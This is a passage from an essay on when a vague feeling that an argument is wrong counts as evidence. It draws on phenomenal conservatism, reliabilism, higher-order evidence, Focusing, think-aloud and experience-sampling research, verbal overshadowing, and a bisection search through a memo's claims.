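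The most serious objection to phenomenal conservatism is that an unjustified belief can cause a seeming that then counts as support for it. In an example by the philosopher Susanna Siegel, Jill believes for no good reason that Jack is angry, and this belief makes his face look angry to her. If she doesn't realize this, the theory implies that the way his face looks gives her some justification for believing he is angry. Similarly, a manager who decided without evidence that a writer was incompetent might start to sense mistakes in everything he wrote and take these feelings as proof.

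Some defenders reply that Jill is irrational but her belief is reasonable, given how Jack looks to her. This position is coherent, but it removes any link between justification and truth. Moretti (2015), in *Phenomenal Conservatism*, lists inconsistency with Bayesian reasoning among the main criticisms of the theory, and the arithmetic above shows one place where they could conflict. If a feeling arises equally often for flawed and sound arguments, it leaves the chance of a flaw at 10%, however strongly the argument seems wrong. Huemer could answer that anyone who learned these rates would have a defeater. But then the rates determine what the feeling is worth as evidence, and the seeming only provides some grounds for belief until the person learns them.

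### Asking for a track record

Reliabilists think a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to lead to true beliefs. The process only has to be reliable, and people use its track record to find out whether it is. This explains why an experienced editor's hunch deserves more trust than a beginner's, even if both feel equally sure, and why Jill's impression of Jack deserves none. The manager also doesn't need to be able to explain her unease, as long as it usually accompanies real mistakes.

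But a feeling may need more than reliability to justify a belief. Imagine a woman whose premonitions are usually right, but who has no evidence that they are, or that anyone can have such a power. It seems unreasonable for her to believe them. Harrison (2021), in *Affective justification*, argues that such cases defeat reliabilism about emotions, and proposes that an emotion can justify a belief when it comes from a competence the person has learned.

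A known track record would also meet the objection, but someone has to compile it independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes a trap called bootstrapping, in which a person checks her judgments against those same judgments and concludes that she is never wrong. If the manager counted a feeling as correct whenever the memo still seemed wrong to her afterward, she could give herself a perfect score.

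It is also unclear whether the relevant record covers all her doubts, her doubts about memos, or her doubts about dates in this writer's memos. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it makes a practical difference. In the arithmetic experiment, the same people's feelings scored 0.79 when the middle number was not halfway and 0.67 when it was. A narrower record fits the case better but contains fewer examples. Palmira, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check*, suggests classifying ways of inquiring by what the relevant community regards as standard. That may work for running experiments, but few communities regard any particular way of feeling uneasy as standard.

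### Doubting one's own reasoning

A person can follow an argument step by step, find it convincing, and still feel that something is wrong. Her feeling may then be evidence about her own reasoning. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence because it concerns how well she reasoned rather than the subject she was reasoning about.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's main example, a pilot named Aisha correctly calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that her altitude puts her at risk of hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning even though they feel clear-headed. Pilots at that altitude get such calculations right only half the time. She has found no mistake, so it is not obvious whether she should become less confident that she has enough fuel.

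Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, argues that people should become less confident in a conclusion when they have evidence that their reasoning may be impaired. He imagines reasoning that all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, so Ferdinand is not a bull. Then he learns that his coffee contained a drug that ruins this kind of reasoning in 80% of people without their noticing. Even if he is among the 20% who are immune, he would be unreasonable to bet heavily on his answer, or to prescribe a drug dose he had worked out in that state. He also can't argue that he must be immune because his answer is right, since people affected by the drug insist on the same thing. Christensen concludes that he has to "bracket" his original reasoning, at least partly. He could then ask how often people in his position get the answer right, which is roughly 20% of the time.

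The main objection to lowering his confidence is that his evidence about Ferdinand has not changed. The premises still entail the answer, and he saw that they did, so he would be doubting something his evidence proves. The philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues that adding exceptions for such cases to the rules of rational belief leads either to an endless series of further rules or to some rule that no doubt can override. If we can accept a rule like that, we might as well have accepted the original one, which told him to believe what his evidence entails. On her view, Aisha's evidence still supports believing that she has enough fuel, even while she believes she has probably misjudged it. But if she then set off across the Pacific with passengers, most people would call her reckless.

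Miriam Schoenfield's distinction between the best plan to follow and the best plan to make removes much of the conflict. If someone needs to leave at 10:30 but always runs late, the best plan to make is to leave at 10:00. Similarly, "believe whatever your evidence entails" is the best rule for anyone who can follow it perfectly. People who make mistakes, and can't always tell when, do better with a rule of lowering their confidence when they have reason to think their reasoning has failed.

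Aisha and the puzzle solver cannot name a flaw in their reasoning, but they can say why they doubt it, while the manager has only a feeling. That feeling could also be a reason for doubt if we knew how often such feelings were right. In the arithmetic experiment, an answer that felt wrong had about an 80% chance of being wrong, roughly the same as the puzzle solver's answer after the drug. If the puzzle solver should become less confident in his answer, then the participants should become less confident in the answers that felt wrong to them.

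For weaker alarms, it is often sensible to check again before deciding what to believe. Palmira argues that people who receive strong evidence against their own reasoning may not simply keep their belief, because they have a duty to double-check. The rates also help in judging when checking is worthwhile. Suppose rereading a memo takes five minutes and always catches a mistake that would otherwise waste an hour. If the chance of a mistake is 25%, rereading saves 15 minutes on average, so it is worth doing. If the chance is 5%, it saves only three minutes on average, less than the rereading takes.

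### An expert's doubt about a proof

Suppose a mathematician checks a proof line by line and each step seems right, but the proof as a whole still seems wrong to her. According to phenomenal conservatism, she has some reason to believe both impressions, but the theory doesn't specify how to weigh them against each other.

A track record would show how much her doubt is worth as evidence. Suppose that 5% of the proofs that pass her line-by-line check still contain a mistake, and that her doubt persists for half of these and for 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 such proofs, she would doubt about 25 flawed ones and 48 sound ones. So when her doubt persists, the chance of a mistake is about a third, up from 5%. With these invented figures, she should neither announce that the proof is wrong nor build on it yet.

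The chance of a mistake started at only 5% because she had checked the steps. In the calculation, that check is one fallible test and the feeling is another, so the feeling can still count as evidence against the proof even if she believes she has seen that the steps prove the theorem.

Unlike the warning about the drug, the mathematician's doubt can also give other people a reason to question the result. Christensen observes that being told that his coffee was drugged gives him a reason to doubt his answer to a puzzle, but gives no such reason to a friend who solved the same puzzle sober. But if the mathematician's doubts usually accompany mistakes in proofs, they are evidence about the proof, and colleagues who know her record should take them seriously too.

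But she probably has no such record. Neither of the experiments on feelings of error was designed to test experts, and Fernandez Cruz and colleagues excluded mathematicians because the task might have been too easy for them. Hadamard's remark concerns the slips he caught, not the times when a correct result looked wrong. To learn what her doubts are worth as evidence, the mathematician would have to write each one down before anyone knew whether the proof was sound, and keep the records of those that proved unfounded.

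### Discomfort at an unwelcome conclusion

Suppose instead that the manager reads a report recommending that the company close her favorite project. She feels that something is wrong with the argument, but only because she doesn't want the conclusion to be true.

Huemer discusses a similar case in which Sally thinks that a court wrongly convicted her son, only because she can't bear the thought that he is a criminal. He denies that this is a seeming, so it gives her no justification. He is right about pure wishful thinking. But a wish could also make the evidence look weak to her, as Jill's belief made Jack look angry. Phenomenal conservatism would then give Sally some justification as long as she did not suspect that her wish was the cause, even though her impression is no guide to the strength of the evidence.

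Reliabilists can explain this case more easily. Discomfort that comes only from disliking a conclusion will arise as often for sound arguments as for flawed ones, so it doesn't change the chance of a flaw. But the manager may not be able to tell this discomfort from a real alarm. Suppose her usual rates are those in the first example, but when she dislikes a conclusion, she also feels uneasy about half of the arguments that would otherwise have left her calm. She will then feel uneasy about 80% of flawed arguments and 60% of sound ones, and her unease will raise the chance of a flaw from 10% to only about 13%.

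Higher-order evidence can count against the doubt itself. *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence* describes a detective whose evidence points to the butler, but who knows that their friendship inclines the detective to think the butler innocent. If the detective felt that the case was weak, the friendship would be a reason to distrust that feeling. The manager's best remedy is to give the report to someone with no stake in the project. If that reader also feels that something is wrong, the manager's attachment to the project can't have caused the reader's doubt.

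If she discounts her discomfort, she should return to her original 10% estimate of a flaw rather than zero, because arguments for unwelcome conclusions can be flawed too. She should also be less reassured than usual when she feels no unease about an argument whose conclusion she likes. If liking a conclusion makes her feel unease half as often, the chance of a flaw when she feels none is about 8% instead of 5%.

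## Putting the problem into words

Even if the manager knew exactly how often her unease accompanies a real mistake, she couldn't ask the writer to correct the memo without telling him what is wrong with it. To work that out, she will probably try several descriptions of the problem and reject most of them. This is odd, because if she can tell that a description is wrong, she seems to already know what she is trying to say.

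### Whether words find a thought or help to make it

Sometimes people clearly know what they mean before they find the word for it. According to *Tip-of-the-Tongue States Yield Language Insights* in American Scientist, when a word is on the tip of someone's tongue, the brain has selected the right word but failed to retrieve its sounds. A teacher who can't recall a former student's name may still remember where she sat, and he will recognize the name when he hears it.

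People also struggle to state a thought when the words they need are ordinary. The philosopher Léa Salje (2025), in *Saying what one thinks*, imagines a shopper who suddenly has a thought that makes her sad but can't say what it is. She wonders whether she is bored with a friend's complaints about work, and decides that this is close but wrong. Then she recalls a look the friend gave her, and realizes that the friend is deeply unhappy in her job. Salje proposes that the shopper at first had only a jumble of associated ideas, and that she partly created the thought by working them into a form that a sentence could express.

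The philosopher Eli Alshanetsky asks in *Articulating a Thought* how people recognize the right words for a thought if they did not already know what they were thinking. Gaddam, in *Thinking and Speaking*, reconstructs the puzzle as three statements that cannot all be true:

1. A person can put a particular thought of hers into words.
2. To do this, she has to know that the words match the thought, and she knows this partly because she knows what she is thinking.
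3. To know what she is thinking, she needs the words and has to know that they match.

The second and third statements form a circle, since each kind of knowledge depends on the other. Alshanetsky rejects the second because he thinks people have implicit knowledge of their thoughts, which is enough to recognize the right words but not to produce them. Others reject the first because they think no definite thought exists in such cases until the person expresses it.

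Suppose a student raises his hand with a vague objection, the teacher states it for him, and he says that this is what he meant. He might have recognized a thought he already had. Gaddam prefers the view that the student's thought was unfinished and the teacher's words fitted the direction it was taking. That would explain why the student might later decide that the teacher had not captured it. His agreement can't settle the matter, because he would be expected to agree in either case. Researchers could offer different wordings to different students and see whether most of them accept whichever one they hear. Even that would not be decisive, since a student might have had a definite thought and forgotten it.

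Whichever view is right, the manager partly discovered the problem, because claims 3 and 7 conflicted before she described the conflict. But she may not have had the thought "a July start contradicts a hiring date before June" until she put it into words. If so, her statement could be correct about the memo without describing what she was thinking when she first felt uneasy.

### Trying words until one fits

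Eugene Gendlin, a philosopher and psychotherapist at the University of Chicago, built a method around this kind of search. *Crossing and Dipping* (Gendlin, 1995) describes a person who has a gnawing feeling that she has forgotten something. She thinks of things she should have done that day, but the feeling remains. Then she remembers that someone was waiting to have lunch with her. She may be upset about the lunch, but the gnawing feeling eases, which is how she knows that this is what she had forgotten. Gendlin calls such a bodily feeling about a whole situation a "felt sense".

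His other main example is a poet who is stuck partway through a poem and rejects one good line after another. Gendlin (1992), in *Meaning Prior to the Separation of the Five Senses*, insists that the line the poet finally accepts was not already in the feeling. The line "carries forward" the feeling, meaning that it develops the feeling into something new rather than just copying it.

The person who forgot lunch could feel relief at the wrong answer and then find out by telephone that it was wrong, because someone either was or was not waiting at the restaurant. No comparable fact could show that the poet had accepted the wrong line. The manager is closer to the person who forgot lunch, because she can check a description of the problem against the memo.

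The method is called Focusing. Tricycle, a Buddhist magazine, prints instructions that can be summarized as follows:

1. Attend to the felt sense of the whole problem.
2. Find a word or picture for its quality, and let both the feeling and the word change until they match.
3. Ask what makes the whole problem have that quality. Ignore any quick answer that leaves the feeling unchanged.
4. When an answer brings a slight sense of release, stay with it for a while and receive it in a friendly way.

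*The Felt Sense*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, quotes Duncan Sabien's example of someone trying to work out what bothers him about a person named Cameron. He first asks himself whether they have been fighting a lot, and decides that isn't it. He then considers that he never knows what to say, and next that he has to say the right things or everything will fall apart. He finally settles on the complaint that Cameron gets to relax and he doesn't. Most of these attempts develop part of the one before.

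There is some evidence that the process is useful in therapy. Gendlin cites studies in which researchers identified steps of this kind in transcripts and found more of them in successful treatment. But this is a correlation, and patients can get better even if what they say about themselves is inaccurate. His transcripts do show that people don't just accept whatever someone suggests. When a therapist asks one patient whether her difficulty has to do with her father, she considers it and says no.

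The main objection is that a feeling of fit can mislead. A description might bring relief because it is well phrased, flatters the person, or ends an unpleasant search. If people judge that related words belong together because they are easy to process, they might also judge an explanation true because it is fluent. The manager could try "The writer sounds too sure of himself", feel better and stop looking before finding the contradiction in the memo. In *Foreword*, Elbow recommends the felt sense to writers as a source of new ideas but accepts that it does not guarantee accurate ones.

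Gendlin's discussion of chess suggests a better check. He imagines programmers asking chess masters why they chose a move. The masters consult their felt sense of the position and realize that they use some strategies early in a game and others late. The programmers then build this rule into a computer. If the computer plays better, the rule is a good one, whether or not it felt right. But better play would not prove that the masters had been following the rule.

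### Noticing confusion

Writers on LessWrong teach a related skill that they call noticing confusion, a faint sense of discord when what a person sees differs from what she expected. They think people can learn to notice this feeling before they explain it away. One of them distinguishes confusion from surprise, saying that a person is confused only if she has no explanation for what happened. Someone struck by lightning in a thunderstorm has had an improbable experience, but she isn't confused, because she knows how it happened.

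This writer recommends practicing on puzzle games, because they reliably make people surprised, confused or stuck. Beginners make a tally mark whenever they notice one of these states. Later they also respond to it. When confused, they write down what is confusing as precisely as possible or explain it to someone else. The manager could similarly mark the line she was reading when her unease began, which would give her a clue to where the problem is that she might otherwise forget within minutes.

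The evidence for the training is mostly the teachers' own experience. The writer reports that a workshop session went well and that the exercise seemed fake to one participant at first but later felt real. The writer had not yet followed up with participants and acknowledges that longer-term benefits are hard to prove and easy to imagine. The same writer roughly estimates that a sudden sense of a promising insight leads to something at least somewhat useful only 10% to 30% of the time. Another LessWrong writer says that quiet suspicions have been right far more often than louder thoughts. That could be true, but people may remember suspicions better when they turn out to be correct.

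The experiments on curiosity and mental arithmetic suggest that, as the practice assumes, people have faint doubts that their first answers about confidence or error leave out. But the experiments don't show that training makes those doubts more accurate. Training might only lead people to report doubts more often. To find out, researchers would have to measure hits and false alarms before and after the training, and compare the results with those of people who practiced something else.

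### Thinking aloud and sampling experience

Thinking aloud is better supported by evidence. Ericsson and Simon predicted that people could voice their thoughts as they worked without doing better or worse. In 2011, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best tested this in a meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Compared with working silently, thinking aloud had almost no average effect on accuracy (a correlation of −0.03), though it tended to slow people down. People who had to describe or explain what they were doing also took longer, but they did better than those who worked silently.

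The manager could read the memo aloud and comment as she went, probably without harming her judgment. If she said "hm" at claim 7, a recording of it would be better evidence than her recollection the next day. If her colleague made her explain each claim, she would be more likely to find the contradiction, but she might find it because she was explaining, so the recording would no longer show how she would have noticed it by herself. In either case, her silence would be weak evidence that she had noticed nothing, since people who think aloud about Paul the doctor rarely mention the numbers that make them hesitate.

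In the 1970s, the psychologist Russell Hurlburt began developing another method, now called Descriptive Experience Sampling. A participant wears an earpiece that beeps at random, typically six times a day. After each beep, she jots down what she was experiencing just before it. Within 24 hours, an interviewer goes through these moments with her for up to an hour. The interviewer asks open questions, such as what, if anything, she was experiencing, and discourages generalizations like "I'm always talking to myself". Because Hurlburt thinks people need practice at this, he discards the first day's reports.

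Hurlburt's results sometimes contradict what people believe about themselves. One participant, Donald, said his inner life consisted mostly of anxiety, but in many of his samples he was angry at his children. He denied this until he saw the samples. Hurlburt also reports that people often have thoughts with definite content but no words or images. In one sample, Abigail was wondering whether a friend would pick her up in his car or his truck, and nothing in her experience seemed to express the question. If such reports are accurate, at least some thoughts are definite before anyone puts them into words.

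It is hard to know whether people's reports of their inner experience are accurate. In one study, two researchers independently interviewed the same participants and classified their experiences in much the same way. This is good evidence that the findings don't depend on who asks the questions, but a participant could give both interviewers the same mistaken account. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who wrote a book with the psychologist Russell Hurlburt about one participant's reports, still considers such reports too open to distortion. Outside evidence can sometimes help. A participant named Fran said that no part of her mental images stood out from the background. When Hurlburt showed her a picture that most people see as either a vase or two faces, she reported seeing both at once. Her answer fits her description, but it is also a self-report.

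Random beeps would rarely catch the second when the manager's unease began. A researcher could instead show her the memo on a screen and sound the beep shortly after she reached claim 7. If "June" was already in her mind, she could report it before she had worked out the contradiction. That report would be much better evidence than the story she tells her colleague.

### Guided interviews about swapped photographs

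In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) asked whether an expert interviewer could help people overcome choice blindness. They repeated the card trick with 30 management and engineering students. The experimenter planned three swaps for each student. In two of them, he handed over the wrong photograph and asked for reasons, as in the original experiment. In the other, he left the photograph face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes.

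The interviewer asked the student to return to the moment when she saw the two faces, to hear his question again and to see the photographs as she had seen them then. Next he asked what she did first, what happened after that, and how she knew she had decided. He never asked why she had made the choice, and he returned her to the original moment whenever she began to generalize or justify herself. She turned the photograph over only at the end.

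| | Asked for reasons immediately | Guided interview first |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped trials | 48 | 25 |
| Noticed on seeing the photograph | 5 (10%) | 8 (32%) |
| Noticed then or later | 16 (33%) | 20 (80%) |

More than half of the detections after guided interviews came late, when the experimenter asked whether anything had seemed odd or had revealed the trick. The students who had the interview still noticed far more swaps, despite a much longer delay. The experimenter knew which photographs he had swapped, so he could have accidentally given something away. Petitmengin and colleagues reply that the interviewers never suggested what a face looked like, and that anyone can check this in the recordings.

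They attribute the difference to the repeated requests to recall the photographs, which seems right. But they also conclude that the students' descriptions of *how* they chose must be reliable, which does not follow. A student who has recalled a face many times will be better at spotting a different one, but she could still be wrong about whether she looked at the eyes before the mouth, or about what decided her choice. The descriptions were richer, averaging 2,900 words instead of 208, and some students said they had laid one face over the other in their minds like a tracing. But three of the four detailed reports that did not lead to detection were also rich and consistent, so these qualities don't guarantee that someone will notice a swap.

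One transcript shows how hard such reports are to assess. A student named Rodolphe says that when he saw the face he liked, he told himself that the other would need something special to compete with it. The interviewer asks whether he actually said this in his head. Rodolphe answers that it was a reflex, then that he had put nothing into words and had felt "pure emotions". The questions may have led him to withdraw something he had made up or to replace a true report with a false one, and the transcript can't show which.

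To find out, Petitmengin and colleagues suggest comparing people's descriptions with recordings of their eye movements. Researchers could also interview a second group for just as long, having them recall the photographs but never asking how they chose. If that group noticed just as many swaps, memory for the faces would explain the whole effect. In *On the possibility and reality of introspection* (2013), Bitbol and Petitmengin themselves accept that a single person's report may be flawed if readers take it as a complete and objective account of her thinking.

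### When a description gets in the way

Putting something into words can also make it harder to recognize, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing. In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Those who then wrote a description of the robber were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a lineup than those who had listed American states and their capitals.

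Later studies found smaller effects, so Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in many laboratories at once. Participants watched the original 44-second video. Some spent five minutes describing the robber while the others listed countries and capitals, and everyone spent 20 minutes on a crossword puzzle. The first plan mistakenly put the crossword after the description instead of before it. One laboratory noticed this before anyone had analyzed the results, and the organizers decided to run the experiment in both orders.

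| Order of tasks | Laboratories | Effect of describing on correct choices | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video, description, crossword, lineup | 31 | −4.0 points | −7.2 to −0.9 |
| Video, crossword, description, lineup | 22 | −16.3 points | −20.5 to −12.1 |

The effect is therefore real, and its size depends on timing. All 22 laboratories that used the second order found a difference in the same direction. It is less clear whether describing the robber damaged people's memory of him. When people who had described him made errors, they more often said he was not in the lineup and less often chose the wrong man. They may have become more cautious, which could only reduce the number of correct choices because every lineup contained the robber. Alogna and colleagues say that lineups without him would help separate the two explanations.

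The manager is at less risk than an eyewitness because the memo consists of words and she can reread it, though she can't go back to her feeling in the same way. If she writes "The tone is wrong" and then rereads the memo, she may look for tone problems and no longer notice what first bothered her. It would be safer to record where she was reading and how strong the feeling was before she tries to say what it is about.

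### Searching the memo without introspecting

The manager can also find out what her unease depends on without asking herself how it arose. She sets aside some of the claims, reads the rest, and asks only whether they still feel wrong. She has to report a feeling, but not the process behind it. Programmers often find a fault the same way, by removing parts of a program until the fault disappears.

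Suppose one pair of claims causes the unease, and she feels it whenever both are in front of her. If she reads from the start, the memo will seem fine until she reaches the second claim of the pair. So she first looks for the shortest run of claims, beginning with claim 1, that sets off the feeling. The run ends at one of the eight claims, and each test can halve the possibilities. She then keeps the last claim of that run and searches for its partner among the earlier ones.

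| Test | Claims she reads | Do they feel wrong? | What she learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 4 | No | The run ends at claim 5, 6, 7 or 8 |
| 2 | 1 to 6 | No | It ends at claim 7 or 8 |
| 3 | 1 to 7 | Yes | It ends at claim 7, whose partner is among claims 1 to 6 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 and 7 | Yes | The partner is claim 1, 2 or 3 |
| 5 | 1, 2 and 7 | No | The partner is claim 3 |

For some pairs, this search would take six tests instead of five. Even in a report of 100 claims, she would need at most 14 tests to single out one of the 4,950 pairs.

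If claims 3 and 7 no longer feel wrong when she reads only those two, the conflict probably involves another claim too. She can then keep both and look for the third among claims 1 and 2. If her unease comes from distrust of the writer, even claim 1 may feel wrong by itself, and the search will end there. That result would suggest that she was reacting to something other than a clash between claims.

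The weak point is the assumption that the feeling comes and goes with the claims. The manager will still remember claim 7 after she covers it with her hand, so her doubt may persist. She might also feel better about four claims than eight just because a short memo is easier to read. She could reduce both problems by replacing the missing claims with harmless ones, to keep the length the same, and giving each version to someone who had never seen the memo. Imagining that a claim is absent would be a poor substitute for removing it, because she might then answer according to what she thinks ought to bother her.

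Errors also accumulate, since one wrong answer can send the search to the wrong pair. If each answer is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or 59%. She could ask three new readers at each step and go with the majority. Each step would then be right 97.2% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1), and all five would be right 87% of the time. But she would need 15 readers, and they might make the same mistake.

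Checking the result by argument takes much less work. Once the search has narrowed the problem to claims 3 and 7, the manager only has to ask whether both can be true. In doing so, she notices the July start and her own assumption about start dates, and she can now write to the author: "You say we hired everyone before June, but two people seem to have started in July. Did they sign earlier?" If he replies that both signed in May, the memo was consistent all along, even though the search correctly found the claims that bothered her.
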